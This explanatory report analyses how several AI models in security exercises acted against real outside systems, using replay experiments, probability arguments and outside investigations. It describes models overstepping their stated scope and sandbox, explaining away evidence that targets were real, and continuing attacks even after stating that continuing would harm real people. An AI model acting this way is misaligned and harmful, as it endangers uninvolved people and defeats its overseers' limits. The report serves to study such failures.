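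The evidence was mixed. Security certificates matched the genuine ones, but a well-known public file store seemed to be missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. In its reasoning, the model counted 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, 38% as pointing to a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the pieces one at a time counted 66% as pointing to a real system. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5, because the acting model was considering the same question as the copies. The original error was not due to chance, since the model decided on a simulation 75% of the time when the researchers replayed the deliberation.

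Bayes' rule shows why a replica is hard to rule out by observation. Suppose an agent starts with a 0.1% probability that it is on the real internet and a 99.9% probability that it is in an ordinary practice network. It then makes three independent observations, each 20 times as likely on the real internet as in the practice network. Together they multiply the odds that it is on the real internet by 8,000, which raises the probability to about 89%.

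Suppose that the agent also gives a complete replica a starting probability of 1%. The replica would produce the same three observations, so they favour it as strongly as they favour the real internet. The probability that the internet is real is then only about 9%, and more observations of the same kind won't raise it much. The agent's answer depends almost entirely on how plausible it found a replica before making the observations.

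A person would normally consider a working copy of the whole internet far less likely than a mistake in a test's set-up. The model may have had reasons to judge otherwise. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, which may incline its models to assume one whenever they are unsure. The model had also read in its prompt that a real connection was impossible. But it didn't treat the two possibilities evenly. When the researchers gave it only unambiguous signs that targets were real, it left those targets alone and always looked for others that might be simulated.

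The researchers also asked the model whether it had been biased. It at least partly admitted this every time, and in 28% of its answers it then concluded that its environment was real. But in their question they had already accused it of explaining away one side of the evidence, so in some answers it may only have been agreeing with them.

The research model eventually recognised that it was dealing with a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models responded more appropriately, but warned that three separate incidents weren't a controlled comparison. Replays from the same point made this behaviour look much less hopeful.

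| Change to the record | Replays in which the model stopped within 10 actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| The company's details look fictitious | 0% |
| The model's reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Its reasoning begins by saying the environment is simulated | 0% |
| Its reasoning begins by saying the environment is real | 100% |

If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of having stopped after 120 actions would be

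$$1 - 0.945^{12} \approx 0.49.$$

But the chances may not be independent. A model that has just generated reasons to continue is likely to repeat them, so it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which description is more accurate.

Unlike Mythos 5's remarks about its target, the statements that the researchers put into this model's reasoning completely determined whether it stopped. This shows that a firm conclusion about reality could control the model's actions, but not that its original conclusion did, since the researchers wrote these statements.

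In another set of replays, the prompt offered a command for ending a task that had become impossible, without penalty. When the model had just lost its target, it always used the command within four turns. Once it had begun deliberating about the internet, it used the command within ten turns in 40% of replays. Without such a command, deciding that the internet was a replica was one of the few ways the model could keep working without breaking its own rule. When asked whether it would proceed against a target it knew to be real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those cases it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

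### Real, but assumed to be in scope

Claude Opus 4.7 would have passed a test that checked only whether it knew its target was real. The fictional company in its exercise had almost the same name as a real company, and the model found the real company's website on the internet. In its reasoning, the model described the site and its users as real. When questioned later, it said 89% of the time that the company was a real operating business, and 75% of the time that it, the model, was authorised to access the system.

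When the researchers gave it three possible descriptions of the system, it assigned average probabilities of 27% to something built for the exercise, 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% to an unrelated real company. The last was correct. So by its own estimate, there was about a one in four chance that the company had never agreed to take part. Yet it questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

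The edited records show which of these facts its actions depended on.

| Information added to the record | Replays in which it engaged with the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business that was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made none, because the model already thought it was. A tester who divided the possibilities into "test" and "real" would have missed the category that guided this model, "part of the exercise", which could include a real company.

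Opus 4.7 also gave up its claim of authorisation easily. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The model already had all the facts it needed to reach that conclusion, but it hadn't put them together until asked. By contrast, Mythos 5 usually responded to a challenge by defending the claim that let it continue.

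The fourth model, an early version of Opus 4.6, made a similar assumption after its own mistake put its target out of reach. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented this. Its reasoning never described the environment as simulated, but 87% of it described outside systems as connected with the exercise. So only two of the four agents took the internet for a simulation, while the other two thought that real or unidentified systems belonged to the exercise.

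### Whether a stated belief is a belief

The explanation given in July treated the models' statements as reports of what they believed. The replays with Mythos 5 are evidence against this. If the model had been acting on a belief that the target was simulated, that belief should have had less influence when it wrote that the target might be real, but its actions stayed the same. This doesn't show that Mythos 5 secretly believed the target was real.

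An agent can be sincerely uncertain whether its target is real and care very little about being wrong. Suppose finishing the exercise has a value of 1 and harming outsiders has a value of $-h$. If the probability that the target is real is $p$, continuing has positive expected value when $ph < 1$. An agent that continues when $p$ is 0.3 but stops when it is certain the target is real is acting as if $h$ is between 1 and about 3.3. It therefore treats serious harm to strangers as at most a few times worse than failing a test, even though its statements about whether the target is real might be perfectly accurate. This behavior would fit Mythos 5's response to the one line that ruled out a simulation, and it is roughly what Anthropic means by recklessness.

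Alternatively, the model may have had no settled view of the matter. It may have written whatever supported the next step, which would explain why its answers changed when a question was reworded or its record was condensed. If so, there is no single answer to what Mythos 5 "really" believed, but we can still ask which evidence would have changed its actions.

As with the key in the drawers, researchers could separate these explanations better by letting the agent give up something small to find out whether its target is real. If it declines even though it estimates a 30% chance of serious harm to outsiders, its problem is indifference more than ignorance. If it makes the trade, learns that the target is real and then argues that the answer was part of the simulation, its reasoning is at fault. Mythos 5's failure to run any systematic test is some evidence of indifference, but nobody had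 offered it a trustworthy way to check.

Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by leaving its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model claimed that something was fake, and this time the claim was true. Such a test can measure what an agent does when it thinks it is in a simulation, but not whether it would mistake the real internet for one.

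### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic used language models to classify most of the reasoning and answers, and its staff couldn't check every classification. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in single percentages, since a grader that misses half the doubts in one condition will probably miss about half in the other. This reasoning supports the rise from 11% to 88% in the edited records. It supports the comparison between 79% and 1% less well, because one figure comes from answers to a direct question and the other from a grader's reading of free text. The 1% figure also seems to cover only part of the run, since three cases would be 1% of about 300 actions and the whole run contains far more.

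Absolute rates also depend on what counts as going ahead. In the edited records, Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays from the point where it committed to its plan. In another experiment from the same point, it proceeded on the next turn about 77% of the time. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 never proceeded from the same text in that second experiment, so the text didn't lead every model to proceed, although these two were continuing a record that Mythos 5 had written.

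Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate the company's four incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give a METR assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they based it solely on Anthropic's own risk report. METR's report of 5 November is about how Anthropic uses AI in research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation. Neither METR document independently confirms what the models knew.

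The best outside evidence comes from another incident with Mythos 5, in AISI tests where the internet connection was deliberate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. AISI (2026) investigated separately and reports that no real-world harm resulted.

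AISI's researchers recreated the situation in a simulation. They gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* reports that Mythos 5 frequently continued in situations where, when asked, it said that continuing would harm real people. This supports Anthropic's finding, on a different task, of a gap between statement and action.

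The two investigations differ on what stops the model. AISI edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks didn't fall. Anthropic's explicit line about the public internet had stopped the original plan completely. Anthropic's line appeared in a tool's output just before the decision, while AISI's statement was part of a summary, so position may have mattered, as it did for the reminders about scope. The model may also have recognised that AISI's scenario was a simulation.

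AISI's researchers also found that the model's invalid arguments always favoured the conclusion that its targets were simulated. An agent that was merely confused should sometimes have made the opposite mistake. The bias was strongest in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies. Models differed more in Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.
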